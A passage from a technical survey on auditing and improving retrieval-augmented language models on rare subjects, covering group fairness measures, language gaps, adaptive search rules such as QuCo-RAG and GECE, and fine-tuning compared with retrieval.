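Users of *meval* can also examine combinations, such as rare subjects in one language. The number of combinations grows quickly, so users can set a minimum group size and limit how many attributes they combine.

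### Small groups exaggerate the spread

The gap between the best and worst topics is a poor statistic when there are many topics with few questions each. If a system is right 60% of the time on every one of 20 topics, and a tester asks 100 questions per topic, luck alone will put the best and worst topics about 18 points apart. With five topics and 300 questions each, the gap from luck is still about 7 points.

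*Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022), a paper on fairness in the labour market, explains that the highest and lowest group scores in a sample often reflect good and bad luck, which exaggerates the gap between the groups. The remedy is to choose the two groups on one part of the data and measure them on another. A tester can split the questions into five parts, find the best and worst topics on four of them, and measure the gap between those two topics on the fifth. The tester then repeats this until each part has been used once for measurement, and averages the results.

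Resampling the questions to get an interval for the spread doesn't solve the problem, because the interval is centred on an inflated estimate. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) shows that such intervals can miss the true spread far more often than they should, and offers a corrected measure. A simpler version takes the observed variance between topics and subtracts the variance expected from sampling error. If accuracy is around 70% with 100 questions per topic, sampling error alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so an observed standard deviation of 6 points between topics shrinks to about 3.9.

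The same paper warns against the common practice of dropping small groups. These groups often matter most in an audit for rare topics, so it is better to write more questions about them or pool similar groups than to leave them out.

### Groups of queries

Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, tested whether every group of queries gains the same number of points from retrieval and whether every group ends up with the same accuracy. They measure how far a system departs from each condition using the range, the highest group's figure minus the lowest group's.

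A system can give groups both equal gains and equal accuracy only if they were equally accurate without documents. Otherwise, it has to help the weaker group more to reach equal accuracy. For rare subjects, equal accuracy is the more sensible goal.

The data come from the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track, a shared task on ranking Wikipedia articles. Dehghan and McDonald took short articles about cities, geography and military history and sorted them by popularity, age of the subject, age of the article and first letter of the title, with four groups for each. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B then wrote an article from its title, or a title from its article, with and without ten retrieved documents. The score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much of the real text's wording appears in the model's output in the same order.

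Retrieval raised the average score on both tasks with all three retrievers. In most cases it also widened the range of scores across the four popularity groups, as the table shows.

| Task | Reader | Without documents | With documents (three retrievers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles, geography | Llama | 5.7 | 14.7 to 14.9 |
| | Gemma | 8.3 | 16.8 to 20.8 |
| Titles, geography | Llama | 7.0 | 2.0 to 3.0 |
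| | Gemma | 24.8 | 9.6 to 13.9 |
| Titles, military history | Llama | 5.2 | 3.3 to 4.9 |
| | Gemma | 15.5 | 8.3 to 9.2 |

So the same documents on geography pushed the popularity groups apart when the model wrote articles and brought them together when it wrote titles.

The range of accuracy across groups does not show which group is ahead. When Gemma wrote geography titles with documents from BM25, the popularity groups' gains differed by up to 36.7 points, the largest difference in the study. The range of accuracy was 24.8 points before retrieval and 13.9 after. These numbers are possible only if retrieval reversed the order of two groups. One group must have been at least 22.8 points behind the other without documents and at least 11.9 points ahead with them. An auditor should therefore report every group's accuracy along with the range.

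The alphabetical groups provide a check, because the first letter of a title should have little to do with how well a model writes about the subject. Without documents, Gemma's scores for geography titles differed by 20.7 points across the alphabetical groups, nearly as much as across the popularity groups. When the models wrote geography articles, retrieval widened the alphabetical range too, from about 4 points to between 7 and 12.4. Geography has only 144 queries, or about 36 per group, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Much of the measured unfairness is probably noise. Retrieval widened the range across popularity groups more than it widened the alphabetical range, so some of that widening may be real.

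Dehghan and McDonald then looked for causes in three properties of a group's documents:

- How often they appear among the ten retrieved documents. The paper calls this "exposure", which has nothing to do with pre-training.
- How useful they are. The model answers with one document alone, and the document's usefulness is the improvement over the answer without any. A document that makes the answer worse counts as zero.
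- How much the answer relies on them. A separate model judges whether the document's text implies the answer.

Groups with more retrieved documents usually also had more useful and used documents. In several cases, such as the popularity groups in military history, these groups did better. In others, such as the groups by age of subject in the articles on cities, they did worse or gained less. Dehghan and McDonald's explanation for the negative cases is that groups with poor answers have more room to improve, so they can gain a lot from a few documents.

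Each of these correlations is based on four groups, which would be perfectly ordered by chance one time in 24. The three properties are still worth recording in an audit, because each corresponds to a different fix. But counting harmful documents as zero hides the damage they do, which can be most of retrieval's effect on well-known subjects.

### Gaps that cancel out

An average over topics can hide gaps in opposite directions. Park, Rong and colleagues (2026) showed this for gender in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They used questions with many correct answers, all of them people, and offered the model one man and one woman from among those answers. The model could choose the man, the woman, both, neither, or not enough information, and "both" was always right. The gender gap is the share of replies that name only the man minus the share that name only the woman.

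On RoMQA, a question set whose writers started from facts in Wikidata, the system named only the man 9.3% of the time and only the woman 9.2% of the time. These overall rates are almost equal, but within the nine topics the average size of the gap was 1.7 points. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, and positive numbers favour men. The first column shows how much more often the search put the man's article in the top five than the woman's.

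| Topic | Difference in hit rate | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia | +1.9 | −4.1 | −2.6 |
| Human rights | −2.2 | −3.6 | +1.0 |
| Former countries | −0.7 | −1.2 | +0.4 |
| Sociology | −2.5 | −0.9 | −0.2 |
| Computer science | −2.2 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| Literature | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Medicine | −2.8 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Netherlands | −1.0 | +1.9 | −0.5 |
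| Actors and filmmakers | −1.7 | +2.1 | +1.7 |

The search found the woman's article more often than the man's on eight of the nine topics, but the system's answers favoured the man on four of those eight. Balancing the search results would therefore not make the answers even.

The correction works on the reranker, a model that reads each retrieved passage together with the question and picks the few that go to the reader. It has four steps:

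1. Measure which gender the system favours on the topic, using questions kept out of training.
2. For each training question, give the reader each of the 30 retrieved passages on its own, five times, and count how often it names only the man or only the woman.
3. Pair up passages so that one of them leads the reader to name the disfavoured candidate more often than the other does.
4. Train a small set of extra weights for that topic, so that the reranker scores the first passage higher. A penalty keeps the scores close to their old values.

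This cut the average size of the gap by 51%, from 1.69 to 0.83 points, while accuracy stayed at about 55%. On a second dataset, built from the TREC articles, rerankers trained on the RoMQA pairs cut the gap by 40%. With a different reranker or reader, the reduction on RoMQA was 31% to 33%. One reranker trained on all nine topics together did not reduce the gap (1.75 points), because it followed the direction that most topics needed.

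Park and colleagues began with 16 topics that had enough questions and dropped seven because the direction of the gap changed between two halves of the data. The rule is sensible for choosing what to correct, but nearly half of the gaps were too small or noisy to have a stable direction. The rule also uses the test questions, which favours topics with large gaps on those questions.

Accuracy was much more uneven. The system correctly answered 64.6% of the sociology questions and 17.7% of the medicine questions, and the correction left both figures almost unchanged. It answered "neither" or "not enough information" to 59% of the medicine questions, probably because short biographies rarely give details such as a cause of death. Choosing better among the same passages can't add the missing details.

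### Languages

Some languages have far less text on the web than others, so comparing languages is a natural way to look for the effect of pre-training. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports scores with and without plain retrieval for many languages, as a baseline for the paper's own method, which trains a model to search in several languages. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores on two question sets, where retrieval supplied three passages per question.

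| Language | XOR-TyDi | MKQA |
|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 27.0 → 44.1 | 34.3 → 43.8 |
| Arabic | 29.1 → 41.1 | 19.4 → 25.4 |
| Russian | 22.9 → 36.6 | 29.0 → 34.7 |
| Japanese | 13.1 → 23.8 | 18.7 → 27.0 |
| Korean | 21.3 → 13.2 | 12.5 → 17.1 |
| Bengali | 17.8 → 13.9 | not included |
| Telugu | 16.7 → 11.3 | not included |
| English | not included | 59.5 → 52.1 |
| Portuguese | not included | 44.9 → 30.9 |

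Averaged over all 13 languages in MKQA, retrieval appears to do nothing (34.5 against 34.8), because large gains and losses cancel.

Bengali and Telugu have the least web text of these languages, and retrieval lowered the scores in both. Telugu scores also fell with the two other models that Qi and colleagues tested, while Bengali scores fell with one and stayed level with the other. This is the best direct evidence here that retrieval helps less in languages with little training text, but it is weak because Telugu has only 351 questions. The amount of text also can't be the whole explanation, because English scores fell by 7 points, and Korean scores fell on one question set and rose on the other. With the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B, English scores rose by 12 points.

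Some of the losses may come from answering in the wrong language, not from a lack of knowledge. With retrieval, Qwen3-8B answered in the user's language only about three quarters of the time, and a correct answer in the wrong script scores close to zero. An audit across languages needs to record how often models answer in the user's language.

Retrieval can fail in a small language for at least three reasons. One is that the relevant documents don't exist in that language. *On the Consistency of Multilingual Context Utilization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes that searching only in the question's language helps little, or does harm, when that language has few documents, because the information probably exists only in other languages. Consistent with this, *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Task* (2025) found that searching across languages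 helped low-resource languages more than high-resource ones.

Another cause is that the retriever handles the language badly. *KinyaColBERT* (Nzeyimana and Rubungo, 2025) tested retrieval in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda. The main limits on accuracy were pre-trained models' poor coverage of the language and tokenizers that split its words in unhelpful places. A retriever built for Kinyarwanda beat leading commercial ones on a set of farming questions. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026) reports the same kinds of cause for dense retrievers in low-resource languages generally. It also tests retrieval without a model writing an answer, which is the right way to separate this cause from the others.

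The third is the reranker. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *All Languages Matter*, had a retriever fetch 50 passages from Wikipedia in 13 languages and a reranker choose five. With one widely used reranker, well over half of the chosen passages were in English or the language of the question. (The paper gives about 60% in one place and more than 70% in another.)

To estimate how much the reranker's bias lowers scores, Wang and colleagues sorted the 50 passages by language, had the reader answer once from the best five in each language, and kept the best answer. The average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6 with Llama and from 46.7 to 61.3 with Qwen2.5. They attribute this gap of about 15 points to the bias. But part of the rise comes from extra tries, because the procedure gives the reader up to 13 attempts and uses the answer key to pick the best. Even English questions gained 9 points, although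 the usual bias already favours English.

Wang and colleagues' fix suggests that only a small part of the loss can be recovered. They ran four reader models on individual passages, labelled the passages that led to right answers as good regardless of language, and trained the rerankers on these labels. This raised scores by 1 to 2 points on average. But all the questions were translated from English search queries. A preference for English might do more harm on questions that users ask about their own region, because the answer may exist only in the local language. They leave low-resource languages to future work.

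### Separating exposure from coverage and difficulty

These studies all group questions by subject, gender, popularity or language, and none counts how often the subjects appear in pre-training data. They show that systems perform unevenly across groups, but not that pre-training is the cause. A rare topic usually also has fewer documents in the datastore, and its questions may be easier or harder than others. The same limitation applies to the results for the MMLU subjects and for the people in ADAM, whom Cekinmez and colleagues sorted by page views.

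The invented audit table shows how misleading this can be. Film gained 11 points and by-laws gained 14, so exposure seems to matter little. Now suppose the datastore holds the answers to 95% of the film questions but only 35% of the by-law questions, with these gains in each case:

| | Answer in the datastore | Answer missing | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | +13 | −31 | +11 |
| Local by-laws | +59 | −10 | +14 |

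When the datastore has the answer, retrieval adds 46 more points on the rare topic than on the well-known one. Across all questions, almost all of that difference disappears because the datastore is missing documents.

A regression can make this comparison for every question at once. For each question, let *G* be the result with retrieval minus the closed-book result, so it is 1 if documents corrected the answer, −1 if they spoiled it and 0 otherwise. Then fit:

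*G* = *b*₀ + *b*₁·*E* + *b*₂·*C* + *b*₃·*E*·*C* + *b*₄·*D* + a term for each question type

- *E* is exposure, the base-10 logarithm of one plus the number of matching pre-training documents.
- *C* is coverage, which is 1 if the datastore holds a passage that states the answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- *D* is difficulty, the share of several readers that fail the question even with the gold passage.

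The answer to the main question depends on the sign of *b*₁ + *b*₃. If the sum is −0.10, each tenfold increase in exposure lowers the gain by 10 points among questions whose answers are in the datastore, so retrieval helps more on rare subjects. If the sum is positive, retrieval helps less on them.

Min and colleagues report accuracy by the average number of times a question's entities occur in the OLMo 2 corpus, and their system gained most on questions with an average below 50. This average can be high even when one entity is very rare, if another is common. Counting how often the subject and answer occur together avoids this problem.

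Difficulty is harder to measure fairly. *LiveRAG* (2025) uses item response theory, a method from exam design, to estimate how hard each question is from which competing retrieval systems answered it correctly. If those systems fail on some subjects because the subjects are rare in pre-training data, the difficulty score already includes the effect of exposure, and adding it to the regression removes part of the effect being measured. Testing with gold passages, which contain the answer, largely avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to remember or find the fact.

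The audit table should include closed-book accuracy and the hit rate, but the regression should not control for them. Exposure changes the gain from retrieval mainly through these two variables, so holding them fixed would leave little effect to measure.

Exposure and coverage also tend to rise and fall together, as Kandpal and colleagues' counts showed, so a regression needs questions where the two differ to separate their effects. The tester can create these by removing the gold passages for a random half of the questions in each exposure bin and running the search again. Coverage then varies independently of exposure, and the index has to be rebuilt only once. Answers to questions about the same person or place tend to be right or wrong together, so the standard errors should be clustered by subject.

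To compare topics or languages, the tester adds a term for each. If Telugu still gains 10 points less than Finnish at the same exposure, coverage and difficulty, the cause is more likely the retriever, the tokenizer or the reader's command of Telugu. A language's share of the training data is a poor substitute for counts of facts. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) lists Russian, Spanish and Chinese each at 0.13% of Llama 2's training data, but better-worded questions changed the model's recall in completely different ways in the three languages.

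## Correcting the imbalance

If an audit shows worse answers on a rare topic, the repair depends on where the system loses accuracy. Adding missing documents and improving a poor retriever come first, because Taghavi and colleagues are probably right that retrieval can't close the gap while the search misses rare names. After that, a team can change when the system searches and what is stored in the model's weights.

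Two figures for each exposure bin help with the choice: the gain from retrieval if the system searches for every question, and the share of questions for which it actually searches. If the gain is negative on well-known subjects, the system should search less often for them. If the gain is large on rare subjects but the system seldom searches for them, it should search more. Further training makes most sense when accuracy on rare subjects stays low even with gold passages, because better search can't fix that.

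### Skipping the search on well-known subjects

*When Not to Trust Language Models* proposed a simple rule called Adaptive Retrieval. It sets a popularity threshold for each relation, such as "director" or "place of birth":

1. Take a development set, questions with known answers that are kept apart from the test.
2. Answer each question with and without retrieved passages.
3. For each possible threshold, calculate the accuracy of a system that uses passages for subjects below it and the model's weights for the rest.
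4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy for that relation.
5. For a new question, look up the subject's page views and apply the threshold for its relation.

Here is an invented example for questions about film directors, with the films in four equal groups by page views:

| Page views | Without documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 10% | 45% |
| Second quarter | 20% | 45% |
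| Third quarter | 45% | 50% |
| Highest quarter | 80% | 60% |

A system that always searches gets 50% right, and one that never searches gets 39%. The best threshold for deciding when to search lies between the third and fourth quarters and gives 55% accuracy.

On PopQA, the best version gave GPT-3 passages from Contriever for less popular subjects and a passage that GPT-3 wrote itself for the others. It scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than any method that treated every question the same way. Since documents corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%, choosing perfectly between Contriever's passages and none would have scored about 51%. The popularity rule therefore got roughly half of the possible improvement, though this comparison is inexact because the best version also used self-written passages. The rule also cut the cost of using GPT-3 by about half. Models with fewer than 10 billion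 parameters gained much less from it, because they did better with documents on almost every question.

Maekawa and colleagues built a similar rule for WiTQA from their two counts, how often the subject occurs in Wikipedia's facts and how often it occurs with the relation. The system searches only if both counts are low. (One passage in the paper's appendix reverses the rule by mistake.) They chose the thresholds for each relation on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, repeating this for five different splits. Compared with the fixed policies, the rule improved accuracy by 7.7% for Llama 2 70B, 10.1% for GPT-3.5 and 8.1% for GPT-4. With GPT-4, the system searched for only 27.7% of the questions.

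Part of that gain may come from comparing the rule with a weak version of searching every time. The searches used BM25, and the GPT models often declined to answer when the retrieved passage was unhelpful, which counted as a mistake. A better retriever, or a prompt that lets the model answer from its own knowledge, would make searching every time more accurate and reduce the rule's advantage.

Neither rule corrects the imbalance. In the invented example, switching from always searching to following the threshold raises accuracy on the most viewed films from 60% to 80% but leaves it at 45% on the least viewed, so the gap grows from 15 points to 35. The threshold is still worth using because it avoids spoiling answers about famous films, but a team that wants better answers on rare subjects needs something else.

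Both rules also require the system to identify the subject and relation in a question. PopQA and WiTQA supply these, but a live system has to infer them from the user's question, and it will make the most mistakes on obscure names.

### GECE, a score for unusual questions

Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, tried to measure directly how far a question lies outside what a model has learned well. Their score, the Generative Expected Calibration Error (GECE), is:

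GECE = |*M* − *p*| / (*α* · (*ḡ* · *g*))

*M* measures how closely the model's answer matches the reference answer, and *p* is the average probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote. The numerator is large when the model is confident and wrong, or unsure and right. In the denominator, *α* is the average frequency of the words. The gradient *g* is the change that training on this one question would make to the weights, and *ḡ* is the average of that change over the whole dataset. Their product is small when training on the question would change the weights in an unusual direction. A high score marks a question as long-tail. "Who was named African footballer of the year 2014" scores 34.6, and a question about who has played Raoul in *The Phantom of the Opera* scores 112.7.

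The system retrieves text only for the 20% of questions with the highest scores. Adding this filter to six retrieval systems made them 2.1 to 7.3 times faster, but the answers hardly improved. With plain retrieval and Llama 2, the average overlap with the reference answers on Natural Questions rose from 42.1 to 42.9 out of 100. Dropping the word frequency from the formula lowered the overlap by only 0.2 points, while dropping the gradients lowered it by 2.1. So the score probably depends more on how much a question differs from the others than on how rare its words are.

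A larger problem is that computing *M* requires the right answer, which a live system doesn't have. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists GECE among the ways to trigger a search, but the published score can only sort questions whose answers are already known. A team could use it to label training examples for a classifier that sees only the question. The reported accuracies also warrant caution, because Llama 2 with seven billion parameters scores 85.3% on MMLU here, while Fang and colleagues measured 77.7% for the newer and slightly larger Llama 3.1 8B with documents.

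### Searching when the corpus has little evidence

QuCo-RAG, which Min and colleagues published in December 2025, uses counts from the pre-training corpus and needs no reference answer. It gets the counts from Infini-gram and works as follows:

1. A small model picks out the entities in the question, and the system looks up how often each one occurs in the corpus.
2. If the average is below 1,000, the system searches Wikipedia with the question and puts the top three passages in the prompt.
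3. The language model writes one sentence of its answer.
4. The small model turns that sentence into claims, each made of two entities and a relation.
5. The system counts the stretches of 1,000 tokens in the corpus that contain both entities. If any claim has a count of zero, it searches again with the first entity and the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the answer is complete.

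One test question asks for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without documents, the model named the wrong director, Igor Maslennikov. QuCo-RAG found that the film is rare in the corpus, searched, and got the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then wrote that his mother was Anna Żuławski, a name that never occurs near his in the corpus. The system therefore searched for "Xawery Żuławski mother", and the model gave the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek. The second search left out the doubtful name, so the error couldn't affect the results. A competing method, DRAGIN, searches when the model's own probabilities show uncertainty. It rated the wrong director as certain and then searched for his mother.

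Min and colleagues tested the system with three OLMo 2 models on two sets of questions that take several facts to answer. The system beat the best competing method by 5 to 12 points. The table shows the seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one of these sets, 2WikiMultihopQA, with the paper's eight frequency bins merged into three.

| Average occurrences of the question's entities | Questions | No retrieval | One search for every question | DRAGIN | QuCo-RAG |
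|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 297 | 12.1% | 16.5% | 12.8% | 24.9% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 454 | 22.2% | 24.9% | 25.1% | 32.6% |
| Over 1,000 | 249 | 24.9% | 29.3% | 30.9% | 42.2% |

When the average count of a question's entities in the pre-training data was zero, QuCo-RAG beat no retrieval by 10 points, and when it was 1 to 10, by 17 points. Of two methods that rely on the model's own uncertainty, DRAGIN added less than a point and FLARE added nothing. Models are often confident in wrong answers about rare entities, so high confidence is a poor reason to skip retrieval.

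However, QuCo-RAG improved accuracy by 17 points on the most common entities and 13 points on the rarest, so the gap between the two groups grew from 13 points to 17. With samples of this size the widening could be chance, but there is no sign that the gap closed. These questions need more than one fact, which reduces the extra benefit that retrieval brings for rare subjects.

Removing the second check, on what the model writes, lowered accuracy by 5.1 points, compared with 2.5 points for removing the first. The threshold in the first check needs little tuning, since accuracy stayed between 32.2% and 32.7% for every threshold from 1,000 to 10 million. It also made little difference whether the system used the average, lowest or highest count among the question's entities.

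The OLMo 2 counts also worked for models with undisclosed training data. On the same question set, accuracy was 14.1 points higher than with the best competing method for Qwen2.5-32B and 8.7 points higher for GPT-5-chat.

The method has three main limits:

- It matches exact names, so an alias can trigger a needless search. This costs time but seldom accuracy.
- The counts carry no information about anything newer than the corpus.
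- Two entities can occur together without the stated relation. In a sample of questions that the system got wrong, the second check caught only about half of the false sentences.

An optional third check addresses the last limit by searching the corpus for the whole claim as a phrase. It raised the share of false sentences caught to between 77% and 81% and accuracy by 2.1 to 2.4 points, but required 39% to 51% more searches. It probably also flags many true sentences, because even true claims rarely appear word for word. Min and colleagues did not measure how many true sentences it flags.

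### Whether models search often enough on rare subjects

In many current products, the model decides when to search, and models differ widely in how often they do. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) sent the same 1,000 prompts to several models. GPT searched for 14% of them and Claude for 83%. In logs of real conversations, the share of prompts that led to a search has risen steadily, and travel prompts lead to searches more often than health prompts. These rates don't show which models search when they should, since many prompts need no search.

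Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, compared models' decisions about whether to search with the results. They asked seven models to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs, and an AI judge checked the claims. Each model answered without searching, with a required search, and with a free choice of whether to search. The last column shows the score a model would get by using the better of its first two results for each entity. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the brackets give the share of entities for which the model searched.

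| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Decides for itself | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | .70 | .83 | .70 (0%) | .88 (51%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .61 | .76 | .72 (30%) | .81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | .70 | .81 | .80 (56%) | .88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | .60 | .80 | .80 (92%) | .85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | .85 | .86 | .85 (32%) | .94 (39%) |

All seven models scored at least as well when they always searched as when they chose whether to search. Given the choice, Mistral never searched, and it scored 13 points lower as a result. GPT-5.5 answered so well from its weights that, on average, the choice made little difference.

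The hindsight column overstates the possible gain from better decisions, especially for GPT-5.5. That model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the better of two attempts would beat a single attempt even if searching had no effect.

Wu and colleagues didn't sort the entities by exposure, but *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) sorted PopQA questions by page views. It gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, an optional search tool. On 200 questions from the least popular tenth of PopQA, the model answered 29% correctly and almost never searched. Its tendency to search, measured as the probability that its reply opens with a tool call, was nearly the same at every level of popularity. This is the clearest evidence that a model's decision to search can be entirely unrelated to rarity.

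They corrected this without training. They ranked a few thousand questions by the model's tendency to use a tool, averaged its internal activations separately over the top and bottom of the ranking, and subtracted the bottom average from the top one. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model answers makes it search more, and subtracting it makes it search less. On the 200 rare questions, accuracy rose from 29% to 56% with about 1.1 searches per question. In a comparison of five models, accuracy was 18–34% without searches and 44–52% with about one search per question. Nearly half of the rare questions still got a wrong answer, so making the model search every time solves only part of the problem.

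Outsiders can change a commercial model's instructions but not its activations. A prompt that encourages searching is the obvious first thing to try, and Chen and colleagues found that it combines well with steering (58%).

A model's internal state may already contain the information needed for a better decision. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this internal state, to predict when a tool is necessary. On six sets of questions unlike those it was trained on, the probe scored .67 to .80, where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Wu and colleagues trained similar classifiers, which were better than the model's own statements at predicting whether it needed help. Classifiers trained to predict whether a search would help were less reliable, probably because that also depends on what the datastore holds and what the retriever finds,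 and the model's internal state contains little about either.

Searching more also has a drawback on rare topics, where the datastore is most likely to lack an answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching raises accuracy on questions that have an answer but makes models worse at declining to answer those that don't. The problem was worst with reasoning models, noisy search results and long conversations. A team that makes its system search more on rare topics should therefore include unanswerable questions in its tests and count false answers separately.

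A tester can check for too few searches with little effort by logging whether the model searched for each question, then calculating the search rate and the accuracy gain from a compulsory search in each exposure bin. In the opening example, which uses invented numbers, retrieval raises accuracy on rare subjects from 15% to 41%. If the model searches for a random 30% of those questions, accuracy reaches only about 23%, and a tester who looked only at final answers might blame the retriever.

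### Fine-tuning compared with retrieval

Another option is to fine-tune the model on the missing facts. Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2024), in *Fine Tuning vs. Retrieval Augmented Generation for Less Popular Knowledge*, compared this with retrieval on twelve models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters. They had a language model write questions and answers from the opening sections of the Wikipedia articles on the test questions' subjects, then fine-tuned each model on these pairs. For retrieval, they gave the model the opening section itself. The table shows accuracy on PopQA for four of the models.

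| Model | Neither | Fine-tuned | With the passage | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM2 (1.6 billion parameters) | 17.0% | 21.8% | 76.1% | 82.1% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 21.5% | 30.7% | 80.3% | 78.4% |
| Zephyr (7 billion) | 28.2% | 35.5% | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 32.5% | 32.8% | 81.3% | 81.5% |

Fine-tuning added 0 to 9 points, while the passage added around 50 to 60. The conditions favoured fine-tuning, since the training text covered exactly the subjects in the test. When the passage came from a real search by DPR, Llama 3 scored 61.5%, almost twice its score after fine-tuning.

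Soudani and colleagues then split the questions into five groups by page views. Fine-tuning helped in every group, and with Mistral and Llama 3 it helped most on the least popular subjects. Adding the passage also helped most on those subjects, and much more than fine-tuning did. The retrievers did better on less popular subjects, unlike the dense retrievers in *RPDR*. One likely reason is that the collection seems to have contained only articles about the test subjects, so the retrievers had few similar names to confuse with a rare one.

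Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at using a retrieved passage. The figures above come from a light method that trains a small set of extra weights. When Soudani and colleagues instead updated all the weights of StableLM2, its accuracy with the passage fell from 76.1% to 32.5%, although it had learned slightly more facts. Even the light method lowered Mistral's accuracy with the passage on all three question sets, though it raised that accuracy for most models below 7 billion parameters.

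They also found a way to help models use retrieved passages without fine-tuning. Stimulus RAG ranks the sentences in the top three passages and repeats the best one at the start of the prompt. On EntityQuestions with DPR's passages, this raised Mistral's accuracy from 66.9% to 68.5%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 63.9%. In nearly every comparison, a model given this hint without fine-tuning did at least as well as a fine-tuned model given the same passages.

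These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and larger ones may learn from fine-tuning more efficiently and need it less. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored nearly all the Wikipedia facts tested but often failed to recall the rare ones. For those rare facts, letting the model reason before it answers is a better first step than teaching it the facts again.

### More training text or more documents

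Developers who pre-train their own models can also add text on rare topics to the pre-training corpus. Min and colleagues suggest using corpus counts to find the entities that need more text, but did not test this.

In Kandpal's results for BLOOM, accuracy was about 25% for facts with 10 relevant documents in the pre-training data and more than 55% for facts with 10,000. If that curve applied to added text, raising accuracy by 30 points on 1,000 rare facts would take roughly 10 million more documents. Far fewer exist on a topic like Norwegian jazz, so most would have to be synthetic. A retrieval datastore would need at most 1,000 documents, one good one for each fact. Larger models probably need fewer examples in pre-training, but they seem unlikely to need as few as retrieval does.

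Documents in a datastore are also easier to delete, and to correct when a fact changes. Developers should try the datastore first when adding individual facts.

Training text is more useful for abilities that a single passage can't supply. A model that reads a language badly will misread good documents in it. Algayres and colleagues found that models with more training overall handled rare words better, even at equal exposure to those words. General text in the language or field of a rare topic may therefore help more than repeating particular facts. Training text is also more useful for questions that need several facts. In the theory of Blum and colleagues, a model that already holds many of the links between entities needs fewer searches to find the missing ones.

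Accuracy with gold passages distinguishes the two cases. If the model answers 90% of rare questions correctly when it has the right passage, more training text would add little beyond what a better datastore and search could provide. If it answers only 60% correctly, documents alone won't be enough.

### Matching each failure to a correction

The table starts with failures early in the process and is best worked through in order, because a later correction can look useless while an earlier failure remains. Every test should use questions that played no part in the correction, including some about well-known subjects, where several of these changes can lower accuracy.

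| Failure | How it shows | Correction | Test that the correction worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model seldom searches on rare subjects | Low search rate in the rare bins, large gain from a compulsory search | Search every time, change the prompt, or trigger searches by corpus counts | Accuracy in the rare bins comes close to that of compulsory search, without more false answers to unanswerable questions |
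| The datastore lacks the topic | A text search finds no passage with the answer | Add documents, or extract the existing ones again | The hit rate rises on questions written before the addition |
| The search misses documents that are there | The text search finds the passage but the retriever doesn't | Reserve places for BM25, train the retriever on rare names as in *RPDR*, or add background text as Taghavi and colleagues did | The hit rate rises in the rare bins and holds on users' ordinary questions |
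| Answers favour one group within a topic | Gaps between groups, in opposite directions on different topics | Train the reranker separately for each topic | The gap shrinks on new questions while accuracy holds |
| Documents spoil right answers on well-known subjects | Negative gain in the top bins | Set a popularity threshold for each relation | Accuracy beats both always searching and never searching |
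| The model misreads or ignores the passage | Low accuracy with gold passages | Repeat the key sentence at the start of the prompt, or fine-tune lightly | Accuracy with gold passages rises, and the model follows altered passages more often |
| The model has stored a fact but doesn't recall it | Closed-book accuracy rises when the model reasons first | Allow reasoning before the answer | Closed-book accuracy rises most in the rare bins |
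| False claims appear partway through a long answer | The first facts are right and later ones are wrong | Check each sentence against corpus counts and search again | The system catches more false sentences without flagging many more true ones |
| The model reads the topic's language or terms badly | Low accuracy with gold passages, even with simple names in place of the rare ones | Train further on general text in that language or field | Accuracy with gold passages rises, and scores on other topics hold |
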